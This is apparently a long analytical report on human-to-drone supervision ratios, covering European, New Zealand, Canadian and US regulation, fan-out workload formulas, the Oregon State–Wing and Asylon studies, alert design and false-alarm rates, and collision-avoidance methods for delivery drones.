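Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, said that a typical European operation has one person for every four aircraft. Some operators reach 1:10 beyond visual line of sight. The ratio depends on the operator's certificate and its specific operations risk assessment (SORA), and the expected workload, including contingencies, sets the limit. If that is right, European authorities are considering emergency workload well below level VI, the first level at which EASA explicitly includes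 it in the display evaluation.

Adding operators doesn't automatically help. Hately said that in some operations, adding a second had caused confusion because the operators' roles were less clearly defined.

He also described a light show, approved through a SORA, in which two pilots flew 600 drones, or 300 each, which is 75 times the typical ratio. Including the four observers and a project manager who worked alongside them, there was one person for about every 86 drones. Nobody can look after 300 drones individually. The pilots were presumably supervising the show as a whole, ready to stop it if necessary, which is a different job from handling four deliveries to four addresses.

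New Zealand is at an earlier stage. Scott Griffith of CAA New Zealand said one-to-many flight there consisted of light shows and agrichemical work, such as spraying crops. The farming drones stay close to the ground, mostly within sight, and one person may supervise at most three. Aptima gives no reason for this limit, which is low for land with few people on it. Perhaps flying so close to the ground leaves little time to react.

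CAA New Zealand had also proposed a trial in controlled airspace under instrument flight rules. Two drones would follow the same route at different heights, then one would overtake the other, then they would fly in opposite directions. The authority wanted to increase the complexity step by step and eventually try higher ratios.

Craig Bloch-Hansen described the four stages Transport Canada uses for new kinds of drone operation in general: research, special approvals for particular operators, standardised operations and new regulations. Canada had just completed the last stage for flight beyond visual line of sight, with rules due to apply from November 4, 2025. At each stage, the regulator looks at the people, the procedures and the product, and uses what it learns for the next set of rules. Bloch-Hansen gave no ratio in Aptima's account. Most of the European ratios would fall under special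 approvals in the Canadian scheme.

SORA may spread further. Conrado Klein de Freitas of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, said the agency was discussing a move to the open, specific and certified categories, using SORA to assess the risk.

### A calculated case or a fixed number

Regulators can instead write a number into the law, as the US did when Part 107 limited each pilot to one drone at a time. Anyone can check compliance with a fixed number. An inspector who finds one pilot flying two drones without a waiver has found a violation, and doesn't need to understand the software. The number is also the same for every company, so an operator can't get a higher one by hiring a better consultant.

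Another advantage of a fixed number is that it still works when the risk assessment is wrong. If a pilot has four drones, at most four can be in trouble at once, even if nobody predicted the cause.

But a single limit has to cover both good and bad systems, whether they fly over closed fields or city centres. Companies would have little reason to improve their automation if this didn't let them supervise more drones. The number would probably also go out of date, as the US limit has for delivery companies.

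SORA lets the authority take these differences into account. Once the authority has written 1:10 on a permit, an inspector can count drones as easily as under a fixed limit. Checking whether 1:10 was the right ratio is harder, because it requires reading the portfolio and judging the tests, and at level III much of the design evidence may consist of declarations. Two national authorities could set different ratios for similar operations, and an outsider would struggle to say which was right.

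I expect the best arrangement to combine a calculated case for the operation with a ratio on the permit that limits the damage if the case is wrong. Europe already has most of this. The least developed part is the step from the case to the ratio. In its instructions for the form, EASA tells operators to stay within the limit in the flight manual but doesn't explain how the designer should work out that limit.

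## How many aircraft can one person supervise safely?

One person can probably supervise dozens of delivery drones as long as nothing goes wrong. But in an FAA-funded flight test, a pilot with six drones reacted too slowly when three aircraft alerts came at once. The limit depends less on how many drones are in the air than on how many need individual help at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

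The usual starting point is a formula from research on ground robots. A robot left alone works well for a while, then meets an obstacle or drifts off course. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define its neglect time (NT) as how long it can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Someone then has to spend interaction time (IT) getting it going again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is mental and nobody can see exactly when a person is thinking about a robot.

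Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. The fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that would take up all of it:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone flies for 600 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21 drones.

Supervising 21 of these drones would leave no time for breaks, because together they need 630 seconds of attention every 630 seconds. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, a supervisor could handle at most 14 of these drones.

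Olsen and Goodrich warn that the formula has limits. Interaction effort rises as a person takes on more robots, because they have to remember what each one is doing. Neglect time also depends on the person, because people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner. A designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, which raises the fan-out but may not get more work done.

Because of these complications, Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly. One way is to keep adding robots until the team stops getting more done. Another is to give someone more robots than they can use and count how many are working properly at any time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the formula in reverse to calculate the interaction effort from the measured fan-out.

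All of this measures productivity rather than safety. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's main example stops and waits when it reaches an obstacle. A drone that needs help is still in the air, so a delay in getting help matters much more.

### Waiting for the supervisor

Cummings and Mitchell add this delay to the formula as waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds before the supervisor attends to it, the fan-out falls from 21 to 600/60 + 1 = 11. (A drone waiting in a queue doesn't actually use up the supervisor's time, so WT works more like a penalty for neglect. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.)

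A drone that needs help may have to wait because its supervisor is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed. To find out how much each cause matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft followed planned routes to their targets, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

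Failure to notice problems caused most of the waiting: 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These percentages also count the time an aircraft waited while someone worked on its problem. On average, problems went unnoticed for 264 seconds and spent 35 seconds in a queue.

Including the waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software participants used. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The worst result came from software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed problems elsewhere.

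With only three people using each version, the exact percentages don't mean much. Everyone supervised four aircraft throughout, so Cummings and Mitchell calculated the limits instead of adding aircraft until somebody failed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a calculation based only on how long each task takes will be too optimistic.

An average waiting time can also hide the worst case. Suppose all 21 drones in the example need action at once because of a storm. If the supervisor handles them one at a time, taking 30 seconds each, the last drone waits ten minutes (20 × 30 seconds). If one command can safely pause the whole fleet, no drone has to wait, even in a fleet of 210. So two systems with the same fan-out on an ordinary day could have very different limits in a storm.

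### The Oregon State–Wing study

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested Wing's pilots with up to 96 simulated drones in the air. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men with an average age of almost 36 who had been in their current jobs for one month to four and a half years.

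The pilots used Wing's normal interface, along with a display of crewed aircraft, a text weather report and a chat window. They supervised an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth, which was larger than they were used to. Each pilot did two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first, the target was 25–30 drones in flight; three pilots had 10 bases and the other three had 24. In the second, all six pilots had 24 bases and a target of 80–100 drones in flight.

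Every trial had six ten-minute blocks in the same order. Three quiet blocks alternated with one block each of meeting a single crewed aircraft, meeting two, and bad weather. The bad weather required the pilots to pause operations. They also had to keep track of the crewed aircraft, but the researchers designed those encounters so that no pause would be needed.

The researchers estimated the pilots' workload using a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone, arm bands and a noise meter. An algorithm converted the readings into a score from 0 to 100, where below 20 counts as underload and 60 or more as overload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions that tested their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

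| | 10 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Target number in flight | 25–30 | 25–30 | 80–100 |
| Average number in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers on situation awareness | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The average was 76 drones over two weeks of testing, with about 90 in the first week and about 62 in the second. Adams and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, but the workload scores were similar in both weeks.

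Having more than twice as many drones made almost no difference to the average workload. The encounter with one crewed aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount however many drones were flying. In the encounter with two crewed aircraft, workload increased by a very small but statistically reliable amount for pilots with more drones, mostly in the later minutes. The average workload scores never approached 60.

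The eye tracking helps explain this. The pilots spent about 57% of their recorded viewing time on the display of crewed aircraft and only 19% on the display of their own drones. Most of their job was to watch the sky over a fixed area, which stays the same size when more drones are added.

They also had very few decisions to make. A Wing pilot can order a drone to land, or can pause the system, which stops new flights from leaving but lets drones already in the air finish their deliveries. The researchers left the landing command out of these trials because pilots rarely use it. Pausing takes one decision however many drones are flying, so the interaction time per drone was close to zero.

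### Has the study debunked the older theory?

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots perform worse with more drones. But the fan-out formula already allows for a very large number of drones if they hardly ever need individual attention. What the results do challenge is the idea that a ratio such as 1:20 is demanding whatever the system. (The researchers also date the theory to the early 2010s and to ground robots, although Cummings and Mitchell were already testing a version of it on simulated aircraft in 2008.)

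Even this narrower conclusion rests on six pilots. The researchers calculated that six gave them a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a smaller one. The comparison between 10 and 24 bases is weaker still, because it involves two different groups of three people.

The pilots worked for Wing, the trials took place in a Wing training facility, and Wing staff triggered the encounters. This made the test more realistic than one using students and an invented control panel, but it also makes the result hard to apply to other companies, particularly those whose drones fail more often.

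The order of the trials is a bigger problem. Every pilot supervised the larger number of drones second, after an hour of practice with the same kinds of event. Many of them said the start of the first trial felt harder because they didn't know what to expect, and their workload ratings were lower in the second trial. Practice may therefore have hidden an increase in workload caused by the extra drones. The researchers could have checked this by having half the pilots start with the larger number.

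The most important limitation of the trials is that no drone needed individual help. The pilots didn't have to deal with a lost link, a failing battery or an emergency landing, and they only had to watch the crewed aircraft. The fan-out formula predicts trouble when several drones each need something different, and the trials didn't test this.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary the factors they did expect to cause trouble, including the size of the area, drone density and geographical variety. According to Aptima, Adams presented the first-phase results to the m:N Working Group in July 2025.

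### Other research funded by the FAA

Adams had also worked on a project for ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The project's final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), reviewed about 100 papers and found little that would help a regulator set a ratio. Most experiments were simulations with groups of two to twenty vehicles. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate, and very few studies measured collisions, lost drones or airspace violations. The most common measure of workload was participants' own ratings.

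ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* reports that the team first planned to fill part of the gap with a small trial of deliveries on a university campus. In 2021, it dropped the work with human participants and expanded its computer modelling instead. The main model had one supervisor and up to 100 delivery drones. Across 8,875 runs, the number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or nonexistent.

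This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The modelling software normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The team thought that this was unrealistic and replaced it with a logarithmic function, based on how long people take to search among many objects. Adams and colleagues used the same approach to predict the results of the Wing study:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here *w* is the workload from monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload from monitoring one, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. The modellers chose *r* = 0.5, so monitoring 100 drones is about 3.3 times as much work as monitoring one. The software's original rule would make it 100 times as much. ASSURE's team had found no suitable data for more than about 10–15 drones, so it couldn't test the function against real supervisors. A model with this function can't show that workload levels off, because the modellers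 assumed this.

The predictions for the Wing study were also far too high. The model predicted average workloads of 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more, both well into overload, while the sensors measured about 29. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the software's limitations and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job. The pilots also rated their workload as low, so the error is probably in the model rather than the sensors.

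The FAA also paid for a test with real drones. Ljungren (2023), in *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS*, describes how the consultancy Anzen Unmanned analysed the tasks of flying security drones made by Asylon and calculated a limit of six per pilot. Seven pilots tested this limit in a simulator. In June 2023, two of them flew 17 scenarios from a control room in Pennsylvania, with up to six drones at a time, of which two or three were real and the rest simulated. The team added problems such as a lost link, a low battery, a broken monitor and an internet failure. Two of the real drones were at a working airport in New York State, where ordinary air traffic caused further problems.

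Most of the time, the crew coped easily. Their median workload rating was 23 out of 100, compared with 52 for air traffic control tasks in an earlier review of workload studies. Ten alerts about other aircraft required a drone to start an avoidance manoeuvre. This took an average of 3.9 seconds, and the safety analysis had allowed nine.

One response took 24.7 seconds. The pilot was already dealing with two other aircraft alerts, one of them caused by an overly sensitive setting. The drones stayed well clear of other aircraft, but Ljungren concludes that the third simultaneous alert exceeded the pilot's capacity. The limit of six was calculated on the assumption that there would never realistically be more than two alerts at once. Ljungren still considers this a safe assumption for the intended sites, which would be far apart and at least five miles from any airport.

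### Too little to do

The average scores in both the Wing and Asylon tests suggest that supervisors have plenty of spare capacity, which can itself be a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose situation awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overwork.

When the weather turned bad in the Wing study, for example, the pilots had to notice that the weather report had changed and then pause operations. In one version, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, which changed only a few characters in a line of coded text. During the trials with fewer drones, four of the six pilots hadn't paused operations about two minutes after the change. Three still hadn't after more than five minutes, even though the researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect a new report.

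The overall situation awareness score of 92.6% hides this because it includes the quiet blocks, in which the pilots answered every question correctly. The number of drones doesn't explain the lapses, since the pilots did better in the second trial, when they had more drones, though practice probably helped. Pilots might notice a change sooner with Wing's normal weather tools, which the researchers didn't use because they couldn't make those tools show invented weather.

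A delay this long would far outweigh the interaction time in the fan-out formula. If the supervisor in the earlier example took 300 seconds to notice each problem, the fan-out would be 600/(30 + 300) + 1, or about 2.8. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would raise the fan-out only to about 2.9.

Ljungren describes something similar in the Asylon flight test, where a supervisor oversaw the pilot. Ljungren reports that the supervisors were sometimes bored, became complacent, and reacted more slowly when something went wrong. Ljungren also cites research in which people reacted faster and more accurately when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

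Giving a bored supervisor more drones doesn't help if the extra drones give the person nothing to do. In the Wing study, pilots clicked on or consulted something less often when they had more drones, about 206 times per trial compared with about 263 when they had fewer.

Pilots could perform worse on real shifts than in the trials. In the Wing study, an event occurred in every other ten-minute block and the trial lasted only an hour, so it didn't measure how quickly a pilot would react after an uneventful afternoon.

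### What predicts trouble better than the number

Communication may matter more than the number of drones. Another Oregon State study, covered in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Single Operator Can Control 100+ Drones; Revolutionizing Disaster Response*, found that one person could control a swarm of over 100 drones without "an undue workload". Adams, a co-author, called it a first step, not a final solution. At the July 2025 meeting, according to Aptima, she said the need to communicate was what changed workload and performance in swarm operations. Communication was also the most common difficulty crews reported in the Asylon flight test, where the pilot had to talk to up to six people at the launch sites.

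The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on what the drones are doing. ASSURE's researchers compared parcel delivery with a firefighting job in which up to 11 drones of different types work together to start controlled fires along a ridge. The firefighting supervisor had nearly twice as many different tasks as the delivery supervisor, who had up to 100 drones. Supervising 11 drones that depend on each other could plausibly be harder than supervising 100 that work independently, though the comparison comes from an analysis of the two jobs rather than a test with people.

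The effect of spreading the drones over more bases is less clear. In the Wing study, the three pilots with 24 bases interacted with their displays and reference materials almost twice as often as the three with 10 bases, although both groups had about the same number of drones in flight. But individual pilots varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

For drones that need individual handling, the best predictor of whether one person can supervise them safely is probably how often more of them need help than that person can manage at once. This overload can grow much faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, and a supervisor can manage two at once. With six drones, three or more would need help at once for a total of about four seconds in an eight-hour shift. With thirty, the total would be about ten minutes,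 roughly 140 times as long.

Better automation can more than make up for this. If each drone needed help only 0.2% of the time, a supervisor with thirty drones would be overloaded for less than one second per shift, a shorter time than with six of the original drones.

A designer could use this method to work out the maximum ratio that EASA expects in a flight manual. The designer would first test how many different emergencies a pilot can handle in time, preferably near the end of a long, quiet shift. They would then estimate how often each drone needs help and choose a number of drones that keeps overload rare enough.

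The calculation works only if the drones' problems are independent. Storms and shared software faults can affect many drones at once, so the designer would have to show separately that the drones can respond safely by themselves or that one command can deal with all of them.

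## What must the system tell the supervisor?

The FAA's approvals require a company to show the supervisor live data about each drone and alert them to a few kinds of problems. The company mostly decides how early alerts come, which ones take priority and whether the supervisor has to confirm seeing them. These choices can matter more than the number of drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the delay came from problems nobody had noticed.

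### Eight readings and four alerts

The FAA's 2025 waiver for Wing requires the pilot's station to display eight things in real time: the drone's altitude, position, direction of flight, ground speed, distance from the control station, battery condition and command link strength, and the quality of its GPS or other navigation signal.

At eight readings per drone, a hundred drones produce 800, more than anyone can watch, so the pilot depends on the system to point out the ones that matter. Wing's station must alert the pilot when a drone leaves its geofence or loses its link, when the system's performance degrades, and when there is an intrusion, which presumably means another aircraft coming too close.

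The alerts may be audible, visual or both, so a visual alert alone would comply. A pilot could miss one that appeared on the display showing their own drones. Wing's pilots spent little time watching that display in the Oregon State study.

Weather isn't among the four required alerts, although it was what pilots in that study were slowest to notice. Wing may well have a weather alert anyway. The waiver also leaves the details of the required alerts to Wing's application, including how far performance must degrade before the system alerts the pilot.

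Wing's pilots also get warnings from visual observers, who need a hands-free voice link that lets them and the pilot talk at the same time, plus a reliable backup. An observer can describe what an aircraft is doing and answer questions about it. A company that replaces observers with sensors has to put that information on a screen.

### Radar instead of observers

UPS Flight Forward, the drone-delivery subsidiary of UPS, proposed to do this in 2023, and the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) describes the plan. UPS was flying the Matternet M2, a four-rotor drone that follows a fixed route. The pilot stood at one end of the route and an observer at the other, with more observers in between if necessary. UPS wanted to move its pilots to a control room in Kentucky to supervise flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. At The Villages, in Florida, a Raytheon ground radar would watch for aircraft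 in place of the observers.

The radar didn't reduce staffing much at first. In UPS's example, a route that had needed a pilot and two observers would need a third observer once the pilot moved to Kentucky. With radar, UPS planned on one pilot and two ground crew, who would inspect and load the drone but not scan the sky. That is still three people for one drone, so any larger saving would have to come later, from giving each pilot more drones.

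UPS's display uses four colours for an approaching aircraft, based on two zones: a surveillance volume, in which the radar tracks aircraft, and a smaller declaration volume, in which the system raises alerts.

| Colour of the aircraft icon | Spoken alert | What triggers it | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | None | The radar detects an aircraft within its contact area | Stays aware of it |
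| White | None | The aircraft enters the surveillance volume and is heading for the declaration volume | May manoeuvre |
| Yellow | "Caution, caution" | The aircraft is in the declaration volume, but the system predicts that it will stay well clear | May manoeuvre |
| Red | "Warning, warning" | The aircraft is in the declaration volume, and the system predicts that it will not stay well clear | Must manoeuvre |

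The pilot may manoeuvre at any time, and the colours only add information until the icon turns red. The pilot can only make the drone hold its position, reverse course, resume its route or make an emergency landing.

UPS defines well clear as at least 250 feet of vertical separation or 2,000 feet of horizontal separation. It planned its routes at about 275 feet above the ground, so a helicopter at 600 feet could pass directly over the drone and still be well clear. A helicopter at 500 feet would be only 225 feet above the drone and would have to stay 2,000 feet away horizontally. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in about ten seconds. The red alert therefore depends on a prediction, because an alert issued only once the aircraft was too close would leave very little time to respond.

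The colours and distances come from UPS's petition. The FAA's conditions require the pilot to keep the drone clear of crewed aircraft and give way to them, but don't set a distance or a sequence of alerts. The FAA allowed UPS's pilots to hold a lower class of medical certificate, for which it is easier to retake a failed colour-vision test. If any of them has a colour-vision restriction, the conditions forbid the screen from conveying information by colour alone. Spoken alerts accompany yellow and red, but the change from blue to white is silent, so it would need another signal, such as a text label.

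### What the FAA still had to approve

The Air Line Pilots Association objected that UPS had submitted its radar test results confidentially, so the public couldn't judge them. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members fly crop-spraying aircraft at similar heights, had the same complaint. The FAA replied that it had reviewed the confidential material and that the exemption did not approve the radar itself.

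To get that approval, UPS had to show how the system met the relevant parts of industry standards and provide test evidence, including the specific encounters between aircraft it had tested. The FAA could then require a trial in real operations. If the approved system later failed, UPS had to bring back observers or stop flying.

The FAA saw an advantage in radar because, unlike human observers, it doesn't get tired or distracted. But the pilot who has to respond to the radar can get tired or distracted, and the exemption permits a 14-hour duty day. UPS's tests also led it to plan for flights without a "radar observer", which would leave the pilot to handle the alerts alone.

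UPS began with one drone per pilot. The FAA could authorise a higher ratio without rewriting the exemption, and could decide whether to test it first. It also had to authorise the ratio for each pilot. A pilot's training and tests had to include collision-avoidance scenarios and scenarios with the largest number of drones the pilot would supervise. Europe's display objective at level III doesn't require this.

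The exemption was due to end on September 30, 2025, unless the FAA replaced or withdrew it sooner. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2024-02166* (2024) gives UPS separate permission under Part 107 until July 2028, but it can't have replaced the exemption for paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, which need approval under Part 135. If UPS's pilots now supervise more than one drone each, the number would probably be in the company's operations specifications and the pilots' individual authorisations.

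### Five false alerts an hour

UPS reported that its radar produced "minimal false tracks", but the exemption gives no figure. The figure matters because a false-track rate that is minimal for one drone can be a serious nuisance across a fleet.

Take an invented system in which each drone has one real conflict with another aircraft per 1,000 flight hours. The system detects 99% of these conflicts and raises one false alert per 10 flight hours. One supervisor has 50 drones in the air, so the fleet flies 50 hours for every hour of the supervisor's shift:

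False alerts: 50 × 1/10 = 5 per hour

Real alerts: 50 × 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.0495 per hour

Share of alerts that are real: 0.0495/(5 + 0.0495) ≈ 1%

The supervisor gets about 40 false alerts in an eight-hour shift and one real alert about every 20 hours. The system is very good at detecting conflicts, but almost all of its alerts are false because conflicts are rare.

The share of alerts that are real, about 1%, doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. A supervisor with one drone would hear only one alert every ten hours, but 99 in 100 would still be false. The share would also stay at about 1% if the system caught every conflict. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut false alerts about a hundredfold, to one per 1,000 flight hours.

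The example applies to red alerts. A yellow alert isn't false just because the aircraft passes at a safe distance, since the system predicted that. But it still interrupts the supervisor, so a busy area could produce many more interruptions than calculated.

Checking five false alerts an hour, at 30 seconds each, takes two and a half minutes, which would hardly change the fan-out. The greater danger is that the supervisor stops believing the alerts.

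### How people respond to unreliable alarms

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in 1995 by giving people a task while alarms went off. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their responses to the alarms' reliability, so people whose alarms were real a quarter of the time responded to about a quarter of them. The others mostly responded to all of the alarms or none.

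The experiment suggests that telling supervisors to take every alert seriously may not be enough. It would be rash to conclude that a drone supervisor would respond to only 1% of alerts, because a professional with a duty to respond has more reason to do so than a volunteer in a laboratory, and the experiment didn't include alarms anywhere near that unreliable.

Missed problems affect supervisors differently from false alarms. In 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens reported two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone while looking for targets and monitoring its systems. Participants dealt less well with system failures when the automation gave many false alarms. When it missed many failures, their other tasks suffered, presumably because they were checking the instruments themselves. Someone supervising 50 drones could hardly check all the instruments.

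The best evidence against the worry about false alerts comes from air traffic control. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts. Nearly half the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real ones or responded later at centres with more false alerts. Controllers often acted before the alert came.

Controllers could do this because they were already watching the traffic and could judge an alert. A drone supervisor may first learn of a conflict from the alert. UPS's blue and white stages could help, since a pilot who has watched an aircraft approach has some basis for judging the red alert, though this works much better with one drone than with fifty.

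A designer can also reduce false alerts by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more conflicts. Suppose that in the example this cuts false alerts to one per 100 flight hours but lowers detection from 99% to 95%. About 9% of alerts are now real. If supervisors respond in time to 90% of real alerts from the original system and 95% from the less sensitive one, they handle 89.1% of conflicts with the original (0.99 × 0.90) and about 90.3% with the less sensitive one (0.95 × 0.95), which makes the less sensitive system slightly safer. With different response rates the original could easily be safer, so a company would have to measure how its own supervisors respond.

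The conditions on UPS give it a reason to reduce false red alerts, perhaps unintentionally. When a pilot makes a drone hold its position because of traffic, the FAA counts that as an intervention. UPS must report every intervention within 24 hours, then investigate it and send a final report. With 40 false red alerts per shift, a pilot who obeyed the rules would cause 40 investigations a day. But a false yellow alert that the pilot ignores isn't an intervention, and UPS doesn't have to include a count of alerts in its monthly report. So the FAA could receive every report it requires without learning how often false alerts interrupt the pilot.

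### Which alert comes first?

Neither Wing's waiver nor UPS's exemption explains how to rank alerts from different drones. UPS's colours work for one drone because each approaching aircraft has one relationship to it. A helicopter flying through an area with ten drones may be on course to pass too close to one, stay well clear of three and never come near the rest, so it's unclear whether its icon should be red, yellow or white. Red would be the cautious choice, but the pilot would also need to know which drone to move, and a voice repeating "warning, warning" doesn't identify it.

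The system also has to compare different kinds of problems, and a sensible display would rank alerts by how much time the pilot has left to act and whether the drone can handle the problem without help. For example, a drone that has lost its link may already be flying home automatically, while another needs the pilot to act within 15 seconds. The display would put the second drone first, even if both problems counted as emergencies.

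Aviation already has a standard for ranking the alerts of a single aircraft. Section 25.1322 of the FAA's rules for large aeroplanes divides them into warnings, which need an immediate response; cautions, which need a later response; and advisories, which may need one. Designers must rank alerts within each of the first two groups when necessary. These alerts must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, and the crew must generally be able to acknowledge and silence them. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Most of the rule would transfer easily, although it doesn't apply to small delivery drones and was never meant to rank warnings from fifty aircraft.

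### How much time does the supervisor have?

Wing's waiver requires observers to give the pilot enough notice to move a drone in time, but it doesn't set a number of seconds. The FAA is more specific with UPS. If UPS relies on an outside company's service to avoid collisions, its plan must allow for the time needed to respond to the information and for delays in the drone system and the command link, but the FAA doesn't set a maximum for any of these.

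A few seconds can make a large difference to how early the system must warn the pilot. Suppose the radar and link together take three seconds, the pilot takes four, and the drone needs 20 to descend out of the way. An aircraft approaching at 120 knots covers almost 5,500 feet in those 27 seconds. To finish the manoeuvre before the aircraft is within 2,000 feet, the system must give the warning when the aircraft is about 7,500 feet (1.4 miles) away.

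Four seconds is close to the average in the Asylon flight test, but the pilot who faced three alerts at once took almost 25 seconds. With that delay, the warning would have to come at about 2.2 miles. A system designed around the average response would warn the pilot too late when several alerts came together. The designer has to plan for the response time of a busy pilot supervising the full number of drones, or let the drone avoid the aircraft without waiting for the pilot.

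### Did anyone notice?

UPS's pilots must monitor the display and stay aware of every drone under their control. They may not do a second job at the same time, leave their station without a replacement or have non-essential conversations during flights. These conditions make a pilot more likely to notice an alert, but neither they nor Wing's waiver requires the pilot to acknowledge one.

An acknowledgement button would at least let the system pass an unanswered alert to somebody else. UPS planned to have a supervisor in the control room who could assist several pilots, and the alert could go to that person. But pressing a button doesn't prove that the pilot has understood the problem, and after a hundred false alerts the pilot may press it automatically.

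A better check would be to insert an occasional test alert and measure how long the pilot takes to choose the right action. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays and records whether the screener spots them. For drones, the test would have to end before the pilot's command reached a real aircraft, and tests would have to be rare enough not to become another source of false alerts.

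The FAA could settle some of these questions in Part 108, its planned rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review as of December 3, 2026.

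## What keeps the drones clear of other aircraft?

One person can supervise a hundred drones only if that person rarely has to steer one away from another aircraft. To prevent a collision, a person or a system has to notice the other aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and make the drone carry it out. Visual observers do only the first step, while some drones now do all three by themselves. Other operators fly where they don't expect to encounter other aircraft.

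### From observers to onboard software

Visual observers, which Wing's waiver for a hundred drones requires, need the most people, and the pilot still has to act on each warning.

Receivers and ground radar can replace the observers, but the pilot often still chooses the manoeuvre, as in UPS's plan for Florida. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond the pilot's sight by December 2025. Most of these waivers rely on ADS-B broadcasts from other aircraft. At one company GAO met, staff in an operations centre use ADS-B to monitor nearby aircraft and can direct the drones away from them. A pilot who has to choose a manoeuvre for each drone can still handle only a few at once.

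How quickly the pilot reacts matters much less if software chooses and flies the manoeuvre. GAO describes a company whose drones automatically avoid an aircraft, without waiting for the supervisor, once ADS-B or acoustic sensors have detected it. The ADS-B receiver can be on the drone or on the ground.

In shielded flight, the drone stays so close to a structure that other aircraft shouldn't be there. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would cover flight within 50 feet of certain infrastructure, and many police drones already fly on similar terms. The supervisor has the least to do here, since there is supposedly nothing to avoid. But helicopters that inspect power lines fly in these places. In a statement attached to the comments of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025), a group of crewed-aviation organisations told the FAA that crewed aircraft operate safely within 50 feet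 of infrastructure. If a drone relies on shielding alone and a helicopter turns up, nothing warns the supervisor.

### Aircraft that broadcast and aircraft that don't

An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and any nearby ADS-B In receiver can pick up the signal. In aviation, such an aircraft is called "cooperative". One drone operator told GAO that its drones detect cooperative aircraft a few miles away. At 120 knots, an aircraft takes about 78 seconds to cover three miles, which is enough time for a pilot to respond if they aren't busy.

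The US requires ADS-B Out mainly around large airports and at high altitude. Many aircraft that fly as low as drones don't have to carry it, including crop dusters, gliders, balloons and some helicopters. The FAA can also let police and military crews switch it off during sensitive missions. According to AOPA, at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the US have no electrical system to power it. ADS-B also sometimes fails, hills block its signals, and jamming or spoofing can corrupt the GPS data it relies on.

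Detecting a non-cooperative aircraft requires other sensors, and the people GAO interviewed found fault with all of them. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, and clouds may block their view. Microphones also pick up wind and traffic noise. Ground radar works day and night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move.

Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest approach today is to combine ADS-B with one of these sensors. FAA officials also thought a second sensor would help if GPS failed. A drone company objected that extra equipment makes the drone heavier, and so more dangerous to any aircraft it hits.

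### Less than twenty seconds

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon engineers, gives an unusually detailed account of how a drone can avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The engineers simulated Amazon's MK30 delivery drone using a model of its flight controller and onboard detection software. The drone detects an aircraft when it is less than a kilometre away, and the two reach their closest point less than 20 seconds later.

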